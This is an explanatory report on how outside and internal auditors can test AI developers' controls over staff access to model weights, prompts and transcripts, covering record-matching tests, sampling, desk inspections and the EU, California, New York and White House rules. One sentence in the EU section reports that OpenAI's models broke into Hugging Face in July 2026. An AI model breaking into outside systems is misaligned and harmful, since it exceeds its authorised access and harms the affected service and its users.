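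The same audit shows why repeating a procedure is worthwhile. The bureau's laptops had software to stop sensitive data from leaving, but nobody had set it up to catch unencrypted payment information, and the employee sent some to another agency. An auditor could have found the gap within a minute by trying to send a dummy payment file, but would have missed it by only confirming that the software was installed. At an AI developer, an auditor could run the equivalent test by trying to export an invented transcript.

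The PCAOB allows an auditor to call a control effective even if it sometimes fails. This is reasonable for financial accounts, where a few small errors rarely change the totals much, but a single failure around model weights could be a theft. An auditor should find the cause of each failure before deciding it was harmless.

### The six steps for HRS-12

Weights, prompts and outputs appear in the audit steps for HRS-12 but not in the control itself, which covers sensitive organisational and personal data. Weights are plainly sensitive organisational data, but a provider could argue that invented test prompts or routine outputs are not. The auditor should agree a written list of the artifacts in scope with the provider before testing starts. Otherwise the provider can narrow the audit later by deciding that a dataset it doesn't want examined was never sensitive.

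The table gives one way to test each step. Its evidence and tests go beyond the guidelines, which mostly list what the auditor should confirm without specifying how.

| Step | Evidence | A test that a bad programme would fail | How a weak programme could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before access | Dated course records and access logs | Look for anyone who opened an artifact before passing | Everyone clicks through a ten-minute course on their first morning |
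| Documented policies and access-role mappings | The approved map and an export of actual permissions | Compare the two for each person | The map is broad enough to allow whatever people already have |
| Completed, up-to-date training | Completion lists and the course's version history | Check whether the course covers the provider's own incidents from the past year | Someone adds a slide about each incident but no new procedure |
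| Tailoring to roles | The materials for each role | Remove the titles and ask staff which course is theirs | Each course has examples from the role but teaches the same general advice |
| Staff interviews | Answers from people the auditor chose | Ask them to demonstrate a task, then check the logs | Managers coach their staff the week before |
| Communication of changes | Dated notices and lists of recipients | Pick one recent change and ask the people it affects what it was | Staff remember the notice and carry on as before |

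The auditor first has to decide what counts as training. Officials at the Treasury bureau said they had briefed the employee on protecting information before granting access. They could show that a meeting took place but had no record of the topics, and GAO concluded that the employee had received access before completing the required training. An AI developer's auditor should be equally strict and take certificates directly from the training system instead of from a spreadsheet that a manager can edit.

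A high overall completion rate for training can hide gaps among people with privileged access. MeriTalk reported that employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, met a 97% completion goal for training on protecting taxpayers' information, but too few of its contractors had finished essential courses. At a developer with 1,000 staff, a 97% rate leaves 30 people untrained. If 40 people can open the weights, all 30 could be among them. The auditor should ask for the completion rate among people with access to each artifact, with contractors counted separately.

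In the second step, auditors compare the access the map allows, the access the approver approved, and the access the system gives. At the Treasury bureau, the employee was supposed to have read-only access to one payment system but for about a day could also change its data. The request had been amended several times, and its final entry confused the administrator who set up the account. An auditor who read only the approvals might have missed the extra access. GAO compared the request tickets with the accounts, their roles and the privileges attached to each role, and read the logs to see what the employee had done.

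To check whether a rule change worked, auditors may learn more from activity logs than from asking staff. Suppose a developer bans staff from copying evaluation logs to laptops from 1 March. If staff made 80 such copies in February and 78 in April, the announcement had almost no effect, even if everyone opened the email.

### Interviews

Interviews give the weakest evidence, but they can reveal things that no system records, such as a shared login or a folder that everyone copies from because the official tool is slow. The auditor should draw names at random from the access list, include contractors, and interview people without their managers present.

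The wording of the questions matters a lot. One question the Cloud Security Alliance suggests is whether a model evaluator knows about the latest clean desk policy, but an evaluator can simply say yes. "Show me what you did with the last log you opened" is harder to bluff, and the auditor can check the answer against the access log the same afternoon. Asking several people the same question also helps. The rule is unclear if five evaluators confidently give five different answers, while if all five use the same sentence, someone has probably coached them.

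An auditor can also test staff without their knowledge. In 2015 auditors from the accounting firm KPMG phoned staff at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), posed as technical support and asked for passwords. They tried 28 people and reached eight, none of whom gave a password, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Information Technology Management Letter for the Office of Financial Management* (2016). An AI developer's auditor could call a labelling contractor and ask for a copy of a transcript. Such calls need senior management's consent beforehand, and nobody should discipline a contractor for failing one.

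### Matching the records

The most useful single test for HRS-12 finds everyone who opened production weights before completing training or after leaving the role that allowed it. It needs four lists:

1. The staff list, from the personnel system, has the start and end dates of every role each person held.
2. The training records show who passed which course, and when.
3. The access grants show who could open the weights, from when until when.
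4. The access logs, from the system that stores the weights, show who did open them.

The auditor joins the lists by staff number, since names and email addresses change. A log entry is an exception if, at the time of access, the person had not passed the course within the past year, did not hold a role that the map allows, or had no valid grant. A grant that stays active after the person's role ends is also an exception, even if nobody used it.

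Here are five invented results from an audit of the first half of 2026:

| Identity | Held an allowed role | Passed the course | Access grant | Opened the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | All period | 9 January | From 12 January | 14 April | No exception |
| Priya | From 2 February | 20 February | From 3 February | 11 February, 4 March | First opening was nine days before training |
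| Marcus | Until 30 April | 12 January | 15 January to 9 June | 3 March, 21 May | Second opening was three weeks after he left the role |
| Joan | Until 30 April | 12 January | From 15 January, still active | Never | Unused access, two months overdue for removal |
| deploy-07 | Not on the staff list | No record | From 2025 | Every night | Unmatched, owner unknown |

The test relies mostly on dates. If the auditor had asked in July whether everyone with access had completed training, Priya would have counted as compliant. A check of current permissions in July would have missed Marcus, because somebody had removed his access by then. Joan appears only because the test includes grants as well as logs.

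The last row is a service account, which is easy to lose when two lists are joined. Database software often keeps only the rows that appear in both lists, so an account with no staff number disappears without warning. The auditor should keep every unmatched row and have the developer trace it to an owner. Time zones cause smaller errors. A course passed at 6 p.m. in San Francisco has the next day's date in a system that uses universal time, so same-day access could be mistaken for a violation.

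The auditor then has to ask about reasons. Priya may have opened the weights during an outage with a colleague's authorisation. If so, there should be a record of it from that day, which is much stronger evidence than an explanation written after the auditor asks.

### Are the lists complete?

A matching test can't find people who are missing from the lists. The Cloud Security Alliance deals with this problem in its steps for AIS-04, on secure development, where auditors check a provider's inventory of models against training job logs and deployment pipelines. Auditors can check for missing people in the same way, by comparing the staff list with payroll and invoices from contracting firms. To test the access log, the auditor can watch an engineer open a harmless file in the weight store at a known time, then look for the entry.

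Missing log entries are common enough to worry about. The IRS's inspector general has repeatedly found that the agency doesn't ensure all its sensitive systems produce complete, accurate and usable logs, according to The Independent's *IRS watchdog*. Logs from an outside cloud supplier need another check, because the developer might lose or remove rows before giving them to the auditor. For financial audits, the PCAOB (2025) now requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from an outside source and gave to them. An auditor of access logs could meet a similar standard by watching the export or getting the file directly from the supplier.

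TIGTA's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024) checked 18,454 contractors listed as active in the personnel system against their assigned contracts. It found that 1,821 of them, or 10%, were no longer on any contract. Most of these had lost their access, but 13 still had both a badge and network access, and 12 of those 13 could reach sensitive data. Two more had network access without a badge. The personnel system was wrong far more often than the access was, so an auditor who checked only that system would have greatly overestimated the danger.

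TIGTA could not check 299 of the 1,821 people because the IRS couldn't find the identification numbers it used to track them. TIGTA was right to report that number separately. Counting those people as having no access would have made the audit result look better only because the IRS's records were poor.

An audit of 137,375 people who left the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) between fiscal years 2018 and 2021 found that the department revoked 51% of their identity cards within the 18 hours it allows and 22% late, according to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*. It may never have revoked the other 27%. The auditors couldn't be sure, partly because some officials had intentionally left the revocation date blank. The Intercept (2022) reported that filling it in made reports so large that the tracking system slowed down. The DHS inspector general's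 report, *DHS Did Not Always Promptly Revoke PIV Card Access*, recommended that the department record each revocation and find a way to verify it.

Even with perfect lists, the test finds only access that the map doesn't allow. Linwei Ding used his work access to take Google's chip designs, and someone in his position could pass every comparison in the table. The test also misses copies of the weights stored where access isn't logged.

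### How many cases are enough?

A computer can match every record, but a person must make some checks, such as whether the stated reason for an access grant makes sense. Auditors usually review a sample of these cases.

Suppose a fraction p of all grants break the rule. The chance that n randomly chosen grants contain no violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean sample can't rule out at 95% confidence:

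p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random cases, none with a violation | The true failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If 11% of a developer's grants broke the rule, a sample of 25 would still contain no violations about one time in twenty. One violation among 60 cases raises the upper limit from 5% to nearly 8%. The first row applies to KPMG's eight phone calls, but even an upper limit of 31% overstates the assurance they provide because KPMG didn't choose the people at random. The formula fails in the same way if the developer picks the cases or leaves some grants off the list.

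The formula also assumes a large population. If only 40 people can open the weights, the auditor should test all 40. If exactly one of them has improper access, a sample of 25 has a 37.5% chance of missing that person. One person is enough to steal a model, and checking the other 15 might take an afternoon.

Sampling is also a poor way to find rare problems in large populations. According to TIGTA, 279 of the 91,661 users with access to the IRS's sensitive systems in July 2023 (0.3%) had left. A random sample of 60 users would have had an 83% chance of including none of them, and the auditor might then have reported no problems.

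Sampling works better for measuring how common something is. When the IRS said it was correcting its contractor records, TIGTA randomly sampled 72 of the 1,821 people and found that the IRS had updated the records of 37, or 51%. From that it estimated, with 90% confidence, that the IRS had corrected between 752 and 1,118 records. TIGTA rechecked all 13 people who had badges and live network access, and found that two still had network access months after the first check.

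An auditor should also change the tests from year to year, as the PCAOB requires in financial audits. If staff know that the auditor always examines 25 grants from March, they can put that month's records in order and neglect the rest.

### Inspecting desks

For HRS-03, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check the clean-desk policy, its enforcement and its yearly review, and read the incident log for cases of exposed material. None of the six audit steps tells the auditor to look at a desk, so a provider could pass without an office visit. An empty log may mean that the desks are clear or that nobody has checked them.

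In 2015 DHS had KPMG auditors inspect its financial management offices after hours. They checked 68 workspaces, including cubicles, shared areas and places with printers, and found that staff had left sensitive material unsecured in six of them. The auditors had an escort throughout, and department officials confirmed each finding, which prevents later arguments about whether a document was confidential. DHS OIG warned against applying the result to the whole office because KPMG had not selected a statistical sample.

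The next year's audit found problems in three of 69 workspaces, including unsecured laptops and written-down passwords, according to Nextgov's *DHS Workers Left Unsecured Laptops and Passwords on Their Desks* (2017). With numbers this small, the drop from six to three could easily be chance. Other parts of the department did much worse. KPMG's checks at five DHS agencies found unsecured material at 218 of 686 desks, or 32%, and at more than half of the 72 desks at the Transportation Security Administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sensitive docs, computer passwords left unsecured after-hours at five agencies*. A developer shouldn't treat a tidy finance office as strong evidence that its research floor is tidy too.

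An AI developer's auditor could adapt the method in a few ways:

- Draw the workspaces at random from a floor plan that includes meeting rooms, printers and whiteboards.
- Visit at lunchtime as well as in the evening. Laptops go home at night, so an evening visit misses most unlocked screens.
- Leave unused desks out of the count. If half of KPMG's 68 workspaces had been empty all day, the failure rate among the rest would have been 18% instead of 9%.
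- Write down the place, the type of material and its label, without photographing it. A photograph of a whiteboard is one more copy of the research on it.

An inspection that staff know about in advance doesn't measure how they usually behave. Suppose staff leave confidential material on 30% of desks on an ordinary evening, but two-thirds of those people tidy up when they hear an auditor is coming. The auditor finds material on only 10% of desks, which shows that staff know the rule but understates how often they break it. Some notice is unavoidable because auditors need permission to inspect a secure building at night. At DHS, managers signed the authorisation on 20 May 2015, and the department's council of chief information officers received it a week later. Those officials knew about the testing in advance, and any of them could have told their staff.

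A sensible compromise is for senior management to authorise visits over several months, with only the auditor knowing the dates and the escort being told on the day. If the developer also wants an announced inspection, the auditor can do both and compare the results. A large difference would suggest that the policy is clear but staff ignore it, so more training would probably achieve little.

### What auditors may see

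An auditor with access to everything would be another insider risk, and would know the weak points better than most employees do. But auditors rarely need to open the weights, training data or output logs. The matching test uses staff numbers, dates and file names, not the weights. Auditors can test whether a filter removes names from conversations by submitting invented conversations with invented names, and whether a system refuses untrained staff by using a dummy file.

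KPMG's password calls could not confirm that a password was real, because the auditors never tried to log in with any passwords they were given. They had agreed to treat any password that met the department's minimum standard as real. GAO observed the Treasury bureau's systems and read the logs to check what accounts could do, so it could compare the access approved with the access given.

The same audit shows that logs can miss people who watch someone else's screen. A second member of the Treasury team had only "over the shoulder" access, meaning that bureau staff opened payment systems and showed the employee the data. The logs didn't link any of this to the employee, and officials could not give GAO a full list of the systems involved. Logs would also miss an auditor who sits beside an engineer, so the developer should record the names of everyone present at each session and what the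 engineer opened.

An audit is weaker if the developer's staff produce all the evidence, because an engineer who runs a query for the auditor could leave out a row. To prevent this, the auditor should write the query, watch it run on the original system, and compare the number of rows with the system's total. The auditor can also have someone outside the audited team create a few harmless violations beforehand, then check whether they appear in the results.

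Sometimes the auditor has to read real material, such as output logs that staff have labelled harmless. The auditor then needs a row in the access map like anyone else, with an end date, a managed machine and no permission to export. HRS-12 should also apply, so the auditor takes the course first. The audit file needs protection too, because it lists the controls that failed and everyone who can open the weights. It is safest to keep the file on the developer's systems and let the auditor take away only the conclusions and counts, though an outside firm may have to keep more to defend its opinion.

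## Who requires these controls, and how far can an audit of them be trusted?

No law requires an AI developer to adopt the AICM. Developers follow it by choice, or because a business customer demands it in a contract. The laws that bind the largest developers cover staff in much less detail, and a developer can comply with most of them without hiring an outside auditor. When a developer hires one, it usually chooses the firm, pays the fee and negotiates what the firm will examine.

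### Laws and commitments in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | What it asks about staff access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Adequate cybersecurity, with no mention of staff |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Providers that signed it | Six-monthly access checks, background checks, insider-threat training |
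| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | A published account of how they secure unreleased weights against internal and external parties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same account |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Nothing specific |
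| AICM | Voluntary | Anyone who adopts it | Access roles, training and clean desks |

Europe's data protection law applies alongside these rules and is the only one of the binding laws that covers a reviewer who reads a stranger's conversation out of curiosity.

### The EU's security duty and its Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, mentions securing weights and datasets through access controls.

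The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns that single duty into specific measures. Signing is optional, and providers may show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. For staff who work with unreleased weights, signatories agree to:

- authorise each person explicitly, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and recheck the list at least every six months
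- limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface
- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control it
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats
- test the integrity of personnel periodically

The six-monthly check is twice as frequent as the AICM's minimum. But the Code sets no maximum number of people with access, so a provider could cut its list from 600 to 500 and argue that it had restricted access. The Code's insider measures also concentrate on weights. They include checking training data for tampering, but they don't cover reviewers who read users' prompts, and the Code has no clean desk rule. Training staff to spot suspicious colleagues doesn't teach them how to handle transcripts.

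A signatory can sometimes do less than this list suggests. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would do better to download the stronger model, but the conversations of the exempt model's users still need protection. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies doing so to the EU's AI Office.

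The Code's wording on outside review is even looser. It calls for independent external security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", but doesn't specify who decides whether it is. A provider confident in its own security team could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need an outside review, even though such reviews are partly meant to catch overconfidence.

Since August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports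 that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

These are strong powers for a small office. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The chairs who drafted the Code's security chapter had recommended 100. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under its rules. If that assumption is right and all 36 staff did nothing but oversee those providers, there would be about two to seven staff per provider.

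The office also gets information from the companies. Signatories must send it a report on each model that describes their security measures and includes any outside security reviews that confidentiality agreements allow them to share. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of them, but they can't report a theft they haven't noticed. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post. The same article describes a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. An engineer who knows that too many employees can open the weights may be a better source than the company's own report.

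### California and New York

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The word "internal" makes SB 53 the clearest binding statement that staff are part of the security risk.

The law sets no minimum standard, though, so a developer that honestly published a weak plan and followed it would comply. Breaking an ambitious plan could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague. California's attorney general can also act against false or misleading statements about the framework, so a company takes some risk if it claims to have controls that it hasn't put in place.

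The duty covers modifying or transferring weights, but not reading them, and it doesn't cover training data, prompts or logs. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft that had caused neither might therefore owe California no report under that heading, while the EU's Code would require one within five days. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

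New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, isn't in force yet. It closely follows California's approach and adds an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

There is no federal equivalent. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes Congress as deadlocked after earlier attempts to override the states' AI rules.

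### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of oversight a developer should have under the accord: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

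Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, later agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

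Under the Accord's deadlines, a developer could sign a contract with its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, and each company is writing those standards itself. The Accord's controls concern what models do, such as hacking into systems or helping someone make a chemical weapon. None of the four layers covers which employees can copy the weights or read users' conversations. An auditor could still examine staff access, since anyone who can alter a model or its test results can defeat the other controls, but the Accord doesn't require it.

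Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If that happens, whatever the first auditors agree to examine this winter could easily become the template for the legal requirements.

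### What the common certificates attest

Most developers already display some proof of their security. The documents differ in who issues them and how much time they cover:

| Document | Issued by | What it attests | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | An accounting firm | The controls are suitably designed | One date |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm | The controls are suitably designed and worked | Usually 3 to 12 months, in the past |
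| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | The company has a system for managing information security that meets the standard | Three years, with yearly checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The company has a system for managing its AI work that meets the standard | Three years, with yearly checks |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company itself | Its answers to a questionnaire based on the AICM | Until it updates them |

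A SOC 2 Type 2 report is the most informative of these about staff access. The company describes a system and lists its controls, and the auditor tests them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report includes the result of each test. It might show, for example, that the auditor checked 25 staff departures and found two people who kept their access for a week after leaving. The auditor can still give a favourable opinion if such exceptions don't defeat the purpose of the controls, so a reader has to see the report, not just a "SOC 2 compliant" badge, to find out about them.

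The system description determines what the auditor examines. Suppose 90 people at a developer can open model weights, 20 of them through the servers that run its business chatbot and 70 through the research cluster where it trains the next model. For a SOC 2 report on the chatbot, an auditor could flawlessly test the controls on the 20 people's access without the report ever mentioning the other 70. The report would be accurate, and the developer would have done nothing improper, because its customers mainly want to know whether their own data is safe in the chatbot.

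The age of the evidence also matters. If the audit period ends on 30 June and the report comes out in September, a customer who reads it the following May is relying on evidence at least ten months old. Companies often cover the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but they write it themselves.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers a longer period in less detail. It attests that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls, reviews them and corrects failures. The standard lists 93 possible controls, including privileged access and the clear desk rule, and the company may exclude any of them if it can justify doing so. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which customers often don't see. Customers therefore can't tell from the certificate alone whether the clear desk rule applies to the research floor, let alone whether anybody follows it.

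ISO 42001 is an AI standard that covers topics such as responsibilities, the effects of AI systems on people, and the sources and quality of data. It is designed to work alongside ISO 27001, and a company certified only to ISO 42001 has shown relatively little about who can copy its weights.

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme comes closest to certifying the AICM itself. When it launched in October 2025, a company could reach Level 1 by publishing its own answers to the AICM questionnaire. Level 2 required an ISO 42001 certificate and a passing score from software that grades the questionnaire. The software can catch evasive answers but would probably pass a well-written false one. A developer could apparently reach Level 2 without an auditor comparing its training records with its access logs under HRS-12.

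SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates are still useful to a customer who asks for the details behind them. For a SOC 2 report, the most important details are whether it covers the research systems, when the audit period ended, and which exceptions the auditor found. For an ISO certificate, they are what the scope statement covers and which controls the company left out. If a developer refuses to provide these details even under a confidentiality agreement, that is a reason for caution.

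### Four proposed levels of assurance

Customers can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, because both end in a favourable report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. The levels rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how secure the company is:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges particular systems.
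- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers more of its systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** is strict enough to rule out significant deception by the company.

When auditing access to weights, an auditor at the lowest level might read an access log that the developer had exported. At the next level, the auditor might also interview engineers and inspect the research cluster. At the top level, the auditor would have to be confident that no unlisted server holds a second copy of the weights, which is extremely hard to establish when the developer controls all the server lists.

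Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions they relied on change. For staff access, a reorganisation that moves 50 engineers to the model team would be an obvious trigger.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. This doesn't count against the levels themselves, which give a sceptical reader a way to discount weak audits, including audits by those same organisations. However, no auditor has to use the scale, and an auditor who relied on the company's word for nearly everything has little reason to disclose that.

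### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team works at a company all year, unlike outside auditors, who visit. It checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of the managers it examines. Listed companies and banks have had such teams for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing them to AI developers.

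The paper separates audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's governance. Staff access, logging and the protection of weights fall under systems. Access controls change fairly slowly and auditors can usually examine them without delaying a release, whereas tests of a model's dangerous abilities go out of date quickly and can hold a release up. Auditing access controls also suits people with ordinary IT audit experience, who are much easier to hire than experts on dangerous capabilities.

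An in-house audit team exposes fewer secrets but may hesitate to criticise colleagues, while an outside firm is more independent but gives more people access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture in which an in-house chief audit executive directs outside specialists and decides how much each may see. For weights, the in-house auditors could run the tests on the raw logs, and the specialists could check the method and a sample of the results.

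They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would span about three releases. A developer could match its training records against its access logs every week and save the yearly visit for interviews, desk inspections and attempts to get around the controls.

Signatories to the EU's Code have agreed to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another independent body, that their risk management is adequate. The Code recommends that an internal audit team or its equivalent support that person. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning these roles, on the grounds that this part of the commitment most needed clarifying.

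The company pays its internal auditors, and reporting to the board protects them only if the board wants to hear bad news. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve at a fast-moving company still run by its founder. The people who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI staff had taken security worries to the board for years. An audit team would have given the board dated evidence instead of complaints, but couldn't have made anyone act on that evidence.

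### When the client pays the auditor

An auditor who gives a client bad news may lose the client. The best evidence that this distorts results comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

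The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the payment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an access map. But the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, which suggests that incentives rather than a lack of skill made them inaccurate. AI developers could copy most of the design. For instance, the Accord's signatories could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

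Brundage and colleagues support exploring other ways to pay auditors, disclosing financial ties, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want an accreditation scheme and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The PCAOB found in its 2024 inspections that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 39% of the audits reviewed. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, these were licensed firms that knew they might be inspected, and nobody inspects audits of AI developers' staff access in that way.

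### Scope, secrecy and qualifications

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

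She describes a developer that hires a firm to examine a narrow set of controls and receives a favourable report. If serious risks were outside the scope, customers may mistake the report for a general endorsement. If the same firm helped to design the controls, it is assessing its own work. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

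Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her argument doesn't depend on that, though, because the gap is visible in the Accord itself. Wheeler, who has no such firm to promote, makes a similar complaint about scope.

Desai says that technical evaluators understand models while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do everything. This matters more for some staff access controls than for others. An ordinary IT auditor can find an engineer who opened the weights before finishing a training course, but probably can't judge whether an approved research interface would leak the weights over a billion calls. A developer that hires only accountants may get a sound opinion on its paperwork but no assessment of that interface.

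Secrecy makes all these weaknesses harder to see. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement. This is reasonable because a public list of failed controls would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators. Outsiders could learn from even a one-page summary whether the auditor had looked at the research cluster.

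### The allegations about Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked for a former customer of Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, accused it of supplying evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and of drafting auditors' conclusions that audit firms simply approved. If the accusations are true, customers could have shown clean SOC 2 reports for controls they didn't operate.

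Delve called the post misleading. It said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent, licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that the material the writer called invented evidence consisted of templates like those other compliance companies provide.

Both sides' accounts depend on what the auditors did with the material. A template for the minutes of a security meeting is harmless if the auditor asks who attended and checks their calendars, but it becomes false evidence if the company signs it without holding the meeting and the auditor files it without asking. A customer could not tell from the finished report which of these happened at Delve.

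Delve's customers were largely young companies that needed a report quickly to win business. The biggest AI developers have far larger security teams and more to lose, but they buy from start-ups. A labelling contractor's SOC 2 report may be a developer's only information about how the contractor's staff handle conversations from the developer's users. Developers would be safer testing a few controls directly at suppliers with that kind of access, for example by asking for the access records of ten named accounts.

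### Why audits are still worth having

Without an audit, even a flawed one, outsiders usually have only the company's word. They can't inspect access logs, and publishing the logs would expose staff and weak points. Brundage and colleagues argue that independent auditors exist to examine such confidential details, and that other industries manage this routinely.

Preparing for an audit can also be useful, because the developer has to list everyone who can open its weights, and doing so tends to turn up accounts that nobody recognises. An auditor's written finding makes it harder for managers to claim that they didn't know about a problem. That record could matter in court in California, where a misleading statement about a safety framework can bring a penalty.

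Critics of the Accord would rather rely on the law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in a comment quoted by Duball, that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce AI's harms. Liability gives companies a stronger motive than a voluntary audit, but a court usually acts after the harm, and a developer can't recover weights that an employee has already copied. A regulator with 36 evaluators also has too few people to read most of the logs, so it needs someone else to do it.

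An audit's trustworthiness depends on details that the developer can choose whether to disclose. A favourable report deserves considerable trust if the auditor had the raw logs, covered the research systems as well as the product, chose which staff to interview and had no part in designing the controls. If the developer does not disclose these details, the report shows little more than that the developer paid for an audit and passed.
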